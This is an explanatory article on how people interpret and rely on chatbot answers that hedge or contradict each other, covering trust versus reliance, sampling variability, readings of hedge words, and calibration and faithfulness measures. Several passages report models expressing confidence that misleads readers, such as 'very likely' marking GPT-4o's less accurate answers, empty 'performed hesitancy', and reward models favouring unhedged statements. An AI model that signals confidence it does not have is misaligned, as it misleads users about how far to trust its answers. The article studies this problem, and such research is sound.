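# How people trust AI answers that hedge or seem to contradict each other

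## Trust, reliance and the path from a model's doubt to a user's decision

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a passage with likely words. Their answers are equally fluent whether right or wrong. Many contain a hedge, wording that weakens a claim ("probably", "I'm not sure, but"), and asking the same question twice can produce answers that seem to contradict each other. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study how people interpret such answers and whether their interpretations lead to better or worse decisions.

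A man on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. It replies, "I'm not sure, but an occasional dose is probably fine." A week later he asks whether people on lisinopril should use ibuprofen, and it says they should generally avoid it unless a doctor agrees. The two replies may be consistent. Ibuprofen can weaken the drug's effect and strain the kidneys, and the danger grows with regular use, so a pharmacist could give either answer depending on how she understood the question. The model may also have no settled answer and have given one of two by chance, or one reply may be a mistake. The man can't tell from the replies which of these happened. He can reasonably conclude that the answer probably depends on something the chatbot didn't ask about, such as how often he would take ibuprofen, the dose or the state of his kidneys, and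 that it is worth calling a pharmacist. He doesn't yet have good reason to decide that the chatbot is unreliable, or to read anything precise into its "probably".

### Trust and reliance

Whether the man trusts the chatbot is a separate question from whether he takes the tablet. The usual definitions come from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, which covered research on autopilots, plant controls and similar machines. They defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. They linked the two through a sequence from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not fully determine it. For example,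 an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

Surveys measure trust as an attitude. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), between 63% and 70% of respondents said they trusted language models at least somewhat for information on topics such as elections, legal matters and health. Such figures don't show whether the answers people received deserved that trust, or what people did with them.

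For reliance, the natural question is whether the person was right to accept the answer:

| | The person accepts the answer | The person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The answer is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Overreliance and underreliance on automation both have a long record. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty left a faulty navigation system in charge for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. They also describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives a medical example of underreliance, in which a doctor rejects a correct AI diagnosis. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate reliance" to mean telling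 right advice from wrong and acting on the difference.

More trust in a chatbot can raise or lower a user's accuracy, depending on how well she does alone. Suppose the chatbot is right on 80 questions out of 100, and a user who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones accepts half of them and answers the other questions herself. She accepts about 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and rejects 40 right ones. If she comes to trust the chatbot enough to accept everything, her underreliance disappears, but her overreliance doubles, from 10 wrong answers to 20. If she gets 60% right by herself, this raises her score from about 70 to 80, but if she gets 90% right by herself, it lowers her score from about 85 to 80. In either case, she would do better if she could spot the 20 wrong answers, and extra trust does not help her do that.

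The same people can also rely on AI too little in some cases and too much in others. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes a live trivia tournament in which skilled teams passed up correct AI answers (3.9%) more often than they gave up their own correct answers for wrong ones (1.7%).

The table works only for questions with known correct answers, which some questions lack. In the UK survey, 38% of respondents had at least some trust in language models for advice about personal relationships. Researchers can record whether people follow such advice, but they often cannot judge it right or wrong, which makes overreliance and underreliance hard to define.

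### Why one question can get two answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then adds one to the text, chosen at random according to those probabilities. This process is called sampling. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a 70% probability as the first word of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and "No" 30%. If the same question is asked repeatedly, about three in ten answers will start with "No" and usually go on to justify that answer, even though the model hasn't changed.

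Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the most probable token. Answers can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of this variation to the load on the server. The machine processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round at each step, the order can change the result. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and everything after it may differ. The effect on correctness seems to be small. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), rerunning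 four models at temperature zero on 6,596 wordings of school mathematics problems changed between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes, about equally from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

This variation also helps outsiders judge how strongly a model favours an answer. The preference is strong if nineteen of twenty repeats produce answers with the same meaning, but not if they split eleven to nine. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) lists several methods that treat agreement among sampled answers as evidence of confidence. Some first group the answers by meaning, so that "yes" and "usually, yes" count together. Agreement does not guarantee that an answer is correct, though. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave several models a project management exam five times each. No model's score moved by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs,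 but the models could still be consistently wrong on particular kinds of question.

### Four steps, and the argument for hedging

A model's doubt reaches a user's decision in four steps. The first is intrinsic confidence, how strongly the model favours an answer, which researchers estimate from token probabilities or repeated sampling. The second is expressed confidence, the degree of certainty the answer conveys, whether through a hedge, a percentage, a coloured label or a flat assertion. The third is perceived confidence, the reader's resulting impression of how sure the model is or how likely it is to be right. The fourth is the reader's action, which for the man with the headache means taking the tablet, looking the matter up or ringing the pharmacist.

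Something can go wrong at each step between the model's doubt and the user's decision. The model generates its hedges the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a 70% preference may come out as a plain "yes" instead of "probably". One reader may take "probably" to mean close to certain, while another takes it as a polite disclaimer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that people often treated displayed uncertainty as a loose cue rather than a measured indicator of reliability; one participant complained, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Even a reader who understands the hedge may be in too much of a hurry to check the answer.

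None of the four steps includes whether the answer is true. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) point out that when users think of uncertainty, they may not have in mind the probability of a model generating a given output. An estimate of how likely the output is to be correct would be more useful to them.

Kim and colleagues also describe calls from the research community for chatbots to state their uncertainty, in the hope of reducing overreliance. Spelled out, the case for hedging needs four premises, one for each link between the model and a better outcome:

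1. The words track the model's doubt. Hedges appear on the answers in which its intrinsic confidence is low, and those answers are wrong more often than the others.
2. Readers hear the words as meant, so that a hedged answer strikes them as less certain, by roughly the right amount.
3. Readers act on what they hear. They check or reject hedged answers more often, and lean more on the unhedged ones.
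4. Their decisions improve. The wrong answers they now avoid outweigh the right ones they now throw away, along with the time they spend checking.

If all four premises hold, a chatbot that hedges when in doubt serves people better than one that always sounds sure. Each is an empirical claim that could be false even if the others are true. If the chatbot hedged at random, readers who heeded its hedges would discard good answers along with bad ones. The last premise also depends on what readers can do instead, since rejecting a doubtful answer doesn't help someone whose only alternative is a worse guess.

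None of the argument's premises concerns trust. A hedge might improve people's decisions while lowering their trust. It might also raise their trust and make their decisions worse, if admitting uncertainty makes a system seem more trustworthy than it is. Kim and colleagues raised this danger as a reason for running their experiment.

### What the experiments measure

That experiment illustrates the usual methods. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, hard enough that most lay people would not know the answers. Some saw replies from a fictional search engine, with or without hedges, and others answered without it. The replies were right on four questions and wrong on four, so anyone who copied them all would do no better than chance. The researchers placed the hedges at random on right and wrong replies, so the experiment tests how readers respond to hedges, not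 whether real models hedge the answers they are more likely to get wrong.

The most common behavioural measure is agreement, the share of a person's final answers that match the AI's. It is only indirect evidence of reliance, because people may reach the same answer by themselves. In this study, participants who never saw the system's replies still matched 58% of them, so only the difference between groups is informative. In a finer method, people give their own answer first, then see the AI's advice and can revise their answer. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies, of which 20 used this method. It lets researchers pick out the cases where the person and the AI disagreed, then count how often people switched from a wrong answer to correct advice and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. Kim and colleagues did not collect first answers because they had deliberately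 chosen questions that participants could not be expected to answer unaided.

Sixteen of the 22 studies reported accuracy, the share of final answers that are correct. It is the closest measure to what people care about. But it mixes the quality of the advice with the person's own knowledge and judgement, so someone who blindly copies an excellent system will score very well.

Researchers also use ratings to measure trust. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each reply from 1 to 5. A closing questionnaire produced two trust scores, one for beliefs (whether the system is competent, honest and well-meaning) and one for intentions (whether they would want to use it). The study also logged clicks on the sources under each reply, and these show why it helps to observe people as well as ask them. Depending on the group, participants said they had drawn on their own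 reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72% of the questions, but the logs show a click for only 31% to 35%. Some participants may have overstated their reading to look good, and some may have counted reading a link's title without opening it.

Outside the laboratory, researchers can study transcripts of real conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sorted 489,283 pairs of chatbot answers and user replies by whether the user accepted, checked or challenged the answer. Unlike participants in an experiment, these users were asking about things they wanted to know. However, "accepting" only means carrying on without visible objection, and the user may have looked the answer up elsewhere or ignored it.

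In studies of older kinds of automation, people's trust ratings were only weakly related to their actual use of the system. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, averaged the published correlations between the two and found a mean of 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the differences in use. The average is rough because the individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and some came from studies with as few as six people. The weak correlation does not mean that trust is irrelevant. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, found that more reliable automation raised both trust and use, with trust rising about twice as fast.

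The same gap between trust and reliance appears with language models. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, gave 26 researchers an interface that flagged unsupported claims in AI-written text. Their trust ratings fell, yet they edited the text about as much as they did with an ordinary interface. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest change in editing, but its explanation, that checking was hard work and time was short, is believable. Convenience can also lead people to use a source they trust less. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who rated human teachers as more trustworthy than AI but went to the AI anyway, partly to avoid looking foolish. One of them, who thought it terrible at mathematics, said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews cannot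 establish how common this is, but they show how a hedge could lower a student's opinion of an answer without stopping the student from using it. A study that measured only trust would count that hedge as a success.

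## What readers take a hedge to mean

The answer "I'm not sure, but an occasional dose is probably fine" contains two hedges. The case for hedging depends on readers like the man with the headache understanding roughly how much doubt those hedges express. Linguists and psychologists were studying whether people do this decades before chatbots existed.

### What a hedge can do

Linguists' use of the word "hedge" goes back at least to George Lakoff's *Hedges* (1973), which objected to logicians treating every sentence as simply true or false. Lakoff drew on experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider, who asked people to rank animals by how closely they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins came first, followed by eagles, chickens, penguins and, much lower, bats. Lakoff argued that if being a bird is a matter of degree, so is the truth of "A penguin is a bird". Hedges are words that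 make such boundaries fuzzier or less fuzzy. "A penguin is sort of a bird" sounds right, but "A robin is sort of a bird" sounds odd because a robin is plainly a bird.

Lakoff's "sort of" describes penguins, not the speaker's doubts, but later linguists extended the term "hedge" to words that show the speaker's attitude. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) summarises a 2010 account by Bruce Fraser, in which hedges let speakers show how committed they are to the truth of a statement. Fraser also counted softened apologies, promises and requests as hedges. Petcova (2025) gives the example "I should apologize for running over your cat", where "should" weakens the apology but doesn't express doubt about what happened to the cat. People also hedge criticism, requests and bad news out of politeness, to spare each other embarrassment.

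One rough test separates hedges that report doubt from the rest. Imagine that the speaker becomes completely certain of the facts, and ask whether the wording would change. Here it is applied to five things a chatbot might tell the man:

| Sentence | Would certainty remove the hedge? | What the hedge does |
|---|---|---|
| "An occasional dose is probably fine." | Yes | Reports doubt |
| "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure in some people." | No | Limits the claim to some people, about whom the speaker may be sure |
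| "You might want to ask a pharmacist." | No | Makes the advice more polite |
| "This is general information, not medical advice." | No | Limits the company's liability |
| "Everyone is different, and these questions can be complex." | No | Fills space; it would fit almost any health question |

Readers can't always tell whether a hedge expresses doubt. "I think you should avoid it" could come from a doctor who has doubts or from one who is certain and tactful, and a listener would need to know how she talks when she is sure. Similarly, if a chatbot puts a disclaimer under every answer, readers can't use it to identify which answers are wrong. If the disclaimer appears only under answers about drugs, readers can infer that the subject is risky, but not whether a particular answer is doubtful.

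Hedging also raises a question of responsibility. The philosophical essay *Hedged Assertion* is partly about whether a hedged assertion is an assertion or some other kind of speech act. If the man takes the tablet and it harms him, he may feel that the chatbot told him it was fine, and the company may reply that the chatbot only offered a guess.

### The numbers people attach to the words

To find out how much doubt a hedge conveys, if it conveys any, psychologists have asked people to translate words into probabilities. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects results from several such studies. In Lichtenstein and Newman's 1967 study, the average for "likely" was 72%. In Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ranged from 55% to 85%. The paper pools these studies with others and reports averages of 68% for "probable", 66% for "likely",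 46% for "possible" and 20% for "unlikely".

People disagree most about "possible". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports interpretations from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes Mosteller and Youtz's older synthesis of 20 studies, in which answers for "possible" formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 50%. An average between the two clusters describes few of those answers. Presumably some people take the word to mean "it can't be ruled out" and others "it could go either way".

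Readers don't treat "likely" and "unlikely" as exact opposites either. In the human data that Petridis and colleagues use, the average figures for the two words add up to 85%, not 100%. A chatbot's choice between them can therefore change how large a risk seems. Using the pooled averages above, a reader told that a drug is "unlikely" to cause harm would infer about a 20% chance of harm, while a reader told that it is "likely" to be safe would infer about 35%, even though the two statements sound interchangeable.

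According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, people take the same hedge to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event than when it describes a rare one, and the event's severity also affects their reading. A "likely" upset stomach may therefore sound more probable than "likely" kidney damage. Even if a chatbot always used "likely" to mean 70%, it would give different impressions on different topics.

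### Seven languages

A single reader may have only a vague idea of what a phrase means, and an average doesn't show this. Terranova and colleagues therefore asked people for ranges. They had GPT-5 mini, a model from OpenAI, write many versions of the correct answer to each of 100 multiple-choice questions, at several levels of confidence. From these they drew 80 sentences in each of seven languages, 560 in all, and recruited ten native speakers per language. For each sentence, such as "I can say with certainty that it's b", the annotators set two sliders between 0 and 100 to mark the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to give its answer. The researchers told them to judge only the phrasing and to ignore whether they knew the answer.

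The researchers then fitted a curve to each sentence, showing which probabilities readers take it to express. They used Beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose two parameters let them lean to either side and be narrow or wide. They calculated the share of each curve's area that fell inside each reader's range, and chose the curve with the largest product of these shares. For example, a curve with 80% of its area inside one reader's range and 60% inside another's scores 0.48. A curve with 95% inside the first and 10% inside the second scores only 0.095, because mostly missing one reader's range lowers the whole product. If all the ranges share a stretch, the best-scoring curve is a thin spike inside it, however wide the ranges are. The curves therefore capture disagreement between readers better than each reader's own vagueness, for which the width of the ranges is a better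 guide.

In English, the average range ran from 39% to 61%, a width of 22.6 percentage points. The endpoints mean little because they average over hedges that express everything from near-certainty to near-ignorance, but the width shows that a typical reader takes a hedge to mean something like "between 60% and 80%" rather than exactly 70%. The ranges were narrowest in Italian (21.6 points) and widest in Hindi (29.0).

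These figures probably understate how much readers differ. The researchers excluded annotators who gave a very confident sentence a minimum below 40%, or a very doubtful one a maximum above 60%. This left all ten annotators in English, French, German and Italian, but nine in Japanese, eight in Chinese and seven in Hindi. The rule removes people who move the sliders carelessly, but also people who understand the words in an unusual way.

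Languages differed most at the extremes. For the least confident sentences, Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than speakers of the other five languages. For the most confident ones, Japanese speakers gave lower figures than everyone else. These differences may come from the sentences rather than from culture, which is the researchers' explanation. GPT-5 mini wrote a separate set for each language, and native speakers did not check all seven sets before the annotation began. The sentences meant to sound doubtful may, for example, express less doubt in Italian than in German. The cause makes no difference to an Italian user, who reads the Italian that the model writes. But we cannot tell from seven to ten people per language, reading one model's sentences, how Italian or Japanese speakers understand hedges in general.

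For about 11% of the sentences, the ranges split into groups that did not overlap. In English, a single outlier usually explained the gap, but readers were divided over "I guess d", "There's a chance this is correct" and "I barely have any confidence in this". Japanese had the highest share of split sentences, at 25%. Some of these contained double hedges such as "I really don't have confidence, but I'll go with B for now", which some readers took to mean almost no confidence and others a low to moderate amount.

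The reply about ibuprofen is also a double hedge. Duan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that listeners tend to average the terms in such a statement. In their table, "not sure" means a 42% chance and "probable" means 68%. If the man averages the two, he will take the reply to mean that ibuprofen has only a 55% chance of being fine.

### Do the hedges carry information?

Terranova and colleagues also used their curves to check whether models' hedges, taken at the value readers give them, match how often the answers are right. They compared four ways of getting a confidence figure out of 23 open models:

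1. Read off the probability that the model assigns to its chosen answer letter.
2. Ask the question ten times and count how often the most common answer appears.
3. Ask for an answer with a hedge, and convert the hedge into the probabilities that human readers would hear.
4. Ask for an answer with a percentage.

On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, followed by repeated sampling, hedges, and stated percentages. When stating percentages, the models favoured multiples of five and sometimes gave a confidence below 25% on questions with four options, where a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. The ranking suggests that, at least in these models, expressed confidence loses some of the information in intrinsic confidence. It also means that asking a chatbot for a number instead of a word does not necessarily produce a better estimate.

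Whether hedges or token probabilities are more reliable depends partly on the format, though. In a multiple-choice test, the answer is one letter, so the probability of that letter directly measures how strongly the model favors that answer. In an ordinary written answer, token probabilities also reflect how predictable the phrasing is. When the researchers removed the answer options and tested five models, hedges did better but both measures were poor, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 49 percentage points for hedges and 54 for token probabilities. These figures may be too pessimistic for the chatbots most people use, because calibration improved with model size. The models in the study had at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have. The hedges were also less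 reliable in most other languages than in English.

### How models use the words

Petridis and colleagues tested whether models know what hedging words mean to people by asking 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, to give a percentage for each of 11 expressions. The models' average figures were in the same order as people's and mostly close to them. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. The models also gave somewhat higher figures than people for most of the other words.

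A model may be able to give a word's usual meaning without using the word that way. Duan and colleagues estimated how much confidence each hedge or confident phrase deserves when a model uses it. Their method, VOCAL, starts with a set of a model's answers, the hedges and confident phrases in each, and whether each answer was right. It gives every phrase a number, averages the numbers when an answer contains several phrases, and adjusts them until they predict the right and wrong answers as well as possible. Because some phrases are rare, it also pulls phrases with similar spelling towards similar numbers.

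For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answering school science questions, some of the results were far from human usage:

| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Average human reading |
|---|---|---|
| "absolutely certain" | 100% | 92% |
| "confident" | 84% | 90% |
| "I think" | 71% | 63% |
| "almost certain" | 68% | 92% |
| "very likely" | 36% | 85% |
| "likely" | 0% | 66% |

A reader who took this model's "very likely" at face value would be much too confident. "I think", which sounds weaker, was a better sign that an answer was right. The exact values may not be reliable. The zero for "likely" more plausibly reflects a small sample and the fitting procedure than answers with only that hedge always being wrong. The model was also instructed to use expressions from a list, so the table does not show how GPT-4o hedges by default. The safest conclusion is that, on these questions, "likely"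 and "very likely" marked the model's less accurate answers, although people hear them as fairly strong.

Duan and colleagues found that interpreting hedges by the human table separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where answers that sounded surer to a human were slightly more likely to be wrong. So a reader who knows English but not the particular model can get some information from its hedges, but not dependably.

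Models also produce hedges that express no particular doubt. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this "performed hesitancy" and distinguishes two forms. One invokes complexity without saying what is complex, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". The other mentions conditions or viewpoints without specifying them, as in "From a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible". Real markers of doubt give a degree ("probably") or a source ("judging by the biopsy results"). If the chatbot tells the man only "it depends", that is performed hesitancy, but adding "on how well your kidneys work" lets him know what to ask the pharmacist.

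Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models. The models' essays had about 11 instances of performed hesitancy, or empty hedges, per 100 sentences, while both human groups had about 6. The models also used 24 real markers of doubt per 100 sentences, compared with 28 for experts and 18 for non-experts. The problem for readers is that the empty hedges are mixed in with the informative ones. The models left the question open at the end of 24% of their essays, compared with under 3% for experts.

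Two features of the study weaken the comparison. A language model assigned the labels, and Bakhshi did not formally check them against human judgements. The check matters because what counts as an empty gesture is debatable. One of his examples is "It depends on how one defines causation", which does name what the answer depends on. The models' prompts also included an instruction to "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers never received. He suggests that the instruction reduced performed hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it.

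### When there is no hedge

Most sentences people read from a chatbot contain no hedge, so it matters how they interpret plain statements. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which 25 people in the United States imagined playing a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. The questions were about obscure capital cities, and participants saw only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's…", without the answer. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later. They relied on plain openings 86% of the time, almost as often as confident ones (89%), and on hedged ones 10% of the time.

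Changing one word in a hedge can greatly change how often people rely on the answer. Participants relied on "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, "It is likely it's" 68%, "I think it's" 44%, "It is probable it's" 24% and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4%. People assign nearly the same percentage to "likely" and "probable", yet 17 of the 25 participants relied on the "likely" phrase and only 6 on the "probable" one, perhaps just because "It is probable it's" sounded stilted.

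The design exaggerates the effect of wording. Participants had no other information to judge the answers by, and they could look the answer up without penalty, so even slight doubt was a reason to do it. Someone in a hurry, or with some knowledge of the subject, would probably react less strongly to the wording. The experiment also measured whether people relied on the answers, not how confident they thought the answers sounded. People may have relied on plain answers because they expect computers to be right, rather than because the answers sounded confident.

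*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests more directly that readers hear an unhedged reply as a confident one. In the study, 210 people read exchanges about a puzzle and rated how confident the replies of the partner placing the pieces sounded, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary replies without hedges averaged 85.5, although only 36% of the pieces in those puzzles were placed correctly. Longer, more descriptive replies scored about the same (85.7), while hedged ones averaged 58.5.

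Readers can also learn how reliable a particular speaker's hedged answers are. In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues had new participants play 50 rounds with feedback, against a Marvin whose confident answers were always right and whose hedged answers were always wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. These figures exclude the lowest-scoring fifth of players, so they overstate how well participants learned overall. People rarely get this chance to learn with real chatbots, because they often don't find out whether an answer was right, and the hedges don't track accuracy so consistently.

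The language models of 2023 seldom hedged unless asked. When Zhou and colleagues gave nine of them multiple-choice questions without requesting a confidence level, at most about 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. The researchers traced part of the cause to training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second program, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices. The public reward model they tested gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. A chatbot trained to raise its score would learn to leave out hedges. The underlying human choices showed a much smaller bias, with hedges appearing in 5.0% of the rejected texts and 4.5% of the preferred ones.

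## Calibration, discrimination and faithfulness of expressed confidence

If a chatbot gave its confidence as a percentage instead of a word like "probably", the percentages could be judged in three ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, discriminating if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and faithful if they match how strongly the model favours each answer. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so users can't work out which answers to check just from knowing that a chatbot is well calibrated.

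### Calibration and discrimination

A chatbot is calibrated if 70% of the answers it labels "70%" are right, 90% of those it labels "90%" are right, and so on. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

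ECE = sum over bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

A perfect score is 0. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. AUROC is 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

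Here are three imaginary chatbots that each answer the same 100 questions and get the same 60 right:

| Chatbot | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "60%" on all 100 answers (60 right) | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | "90%" on 50 answers (45 right) and "30%" on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.81 |
| C | "99%" where B says "90%", and "95%" where B says "30%" | 0.37 | 0.81 |

B's AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has "90%" and the wrong one "30%". Another 45 × 5 + 15 × 35 = 750 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 375. The total is 1,950 out of 2,400, or about 0.81.

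Chatbots A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but a user with time to check 50 answers would catch many more mistakes with B. If she checks the ones marked "30%", she finds 35 of the 40 mistakes. With A, she has to choose at random and finds about 20. Chatbot C ranks its answers exactly as B does, so a user who knew to distrust its "95%" answers could find the same 35, but most people would take both of its labels as near-certainty and check nothing.

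To apply these measures to hedges, researchers have to turn words into numbers, as Terranova and colleagues did with the ranges their readers gave. ECE depends heavily on the numbers they choose, while AUROC depends only on how the phrases are ordered, and readers agree much more about the order than about exact percentages.

### Faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a standard that does not involve the truth at all. After a model answers a question, they ask it the same question 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the first:

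intrinsic confidence = 1 − (new answers that contradict the claim ÷ all new answers)

Answers that differ without disagreeing, such as "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" for Barack Obama's birthplace, don't lower the figure.

They then estimate the answer's decisiveness, which is the probability that a reader would give to the claim judging only by the wording. A flat statement has a decisiveness of about 1. The score compares the two, averaging over all the claims in the answer:

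faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the headache that an occasional dose is fine, but when the question is asked 20 more times, 8 of the answers contradict this. The chatbot's intrinsic confidence is 0.6, so the flat statement gets a faithfulness score of 0.6. A hedge that readers take to mean 60% would score 1. Hedging too much lowers the score just as hedging too little does. If all 20 answers had agreed with the first, the same hedge would score only 0.6.

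A user can infer from a faithful hedge how often the chatbot would contradict its answer if she asked again. If the man takes "I'm not sure, but… probably" to mean 55%, and the hedge is faithful, he should expect almost half of the replies to the same question to go the other way. A contradiction a week later would then be consistent with the hedge and give him no further reason to doubt the chatbot.

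He can't infer that the answer has a 55% chance of being true. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that learned from conspiracy channels and now repeats the same falsehood every time. By their standard, it should state the falsehood flatly, because a hedge would misrepresent its inner state. They accept this result because they think calibration is too strict a requirement. A model that cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones can be calibrated only by putting the same hedge on everything, as chatbot A does, but it can always report its tendency to contradict itself.

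This definition compares decisiveness, which is how likely the reader thinks the claim is to be true, with intrinsic confidence, which is how often the model's answers agree with each other. The two are equal in a perfectly faithful answer, but readers will draw the right conclusion only if the model's consistency also tracks its accuracy.

The 2024 experiments tested five models from Google and OpenAI on two sets of factual questions, one about obscure films, books and people. One of the models, Gemini Ultra, also rated how decisive each answer was and judged whether repeated answers contradicted it. On 100 examples, confidence scores based on its contradiction judgments correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own. Without instructions to hedge, the models never hedged, even on questions where their repeated answers conflicted. When told to hedge if uncertain, they hedged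 some answers, but often the wrong ones. In one case, a model stated flatly that Harold Pinter wrote the film *The Dress*. With hedging instructions and examples, it replied that the writer was "probably Alex van Warmerdam".

To compare models, the researchers averaged faithfulness within ten bands of intrinsic confidence and weighted the bands equally. A model that never hedges scores 0.5. The models scored 0.52 to 0.57 without special instructions. With special instructions, almost all the scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.63, and the best was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on the obscure questions. Even that is below the 0.75 a model would score by putting "fifty-fifty" on every answer, which would be 0.25 away from its intrinsic confidence on average but would carry no information. A model can therefore get a middling score by hedging often, even if it doesn't hedge in the right places. The paper's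 plots are better evidence of whether the models hedged in the right places, and they show only a weak correlation between how sure the models sounded and how consistently they answered.

### Hedging as an alternative to silence

If a chatbot might be wrong, it could simply decline to answer. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that it should usually answer and hedge. Their argument has five premises:

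1. However much a model learns, it will get some questions about rare facts wrong when it answers from memory.
2. Its confidence separates those mistakes from its right answers only moderately well.
3. A model that keeps silent whenever it might be wrong therefore has to withhold many right answers.
4. A mistake with a suitable hedge does much less harm than a flat one, and a right answer is still useful with a hedge on it.
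5. A model can learn to match its hedges to its intrinsic confidence, because this takes information only about itself and not about the world.

For the second premise, they collected AUROC figures from earlier studies. Most of the figures were between 0.70 and 0.85. One study found an average of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. In another, GPT-4 scored at most 0.79 on medical questions, and in a third, GPT-4o-mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 on facts in biographies. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

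The third premise rests on a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, with confidence scores that were almost perfectly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5% also removed 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more.

The 5% error rate is a share of all the questions, including the unanswered ones, so making the answers reliable requires withholding even more right answers than these figures suggest. Out of 100 questions, the model starts with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. After the cut, it gives 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and leaves 59 questions unanswered, so 12% of the answers a user sees are still wrong. To bring that figure down to 5%, a model with the same confidence scores would have to withhold about 97% of its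 right answers.

The same tradeoff seems to apply to real models. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, most leading models answered nearly everything and made many mistakes, while the more cautious ones declined many questions they would have answered correctly. Yona, Geva and Matias found no model that came close to doing well at both avoiding mistakes and keeping right answers.

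The fourth premise is more doubtful. A faithful hedge passes the model's weak signal on to the user without making it stronger. In the simulation, a user would have to check 59 answers, 39 of them correct, to catch the 20 mistakes that the model would have avoided by not answering. She spends time checking instead of losing answers, which is often better because she knows what is at stake and the model may not. She can let a doubtful film credit pass and look up a doubtful drug interaction. But hedging helps only if people do check, and the argument assumes that they will.

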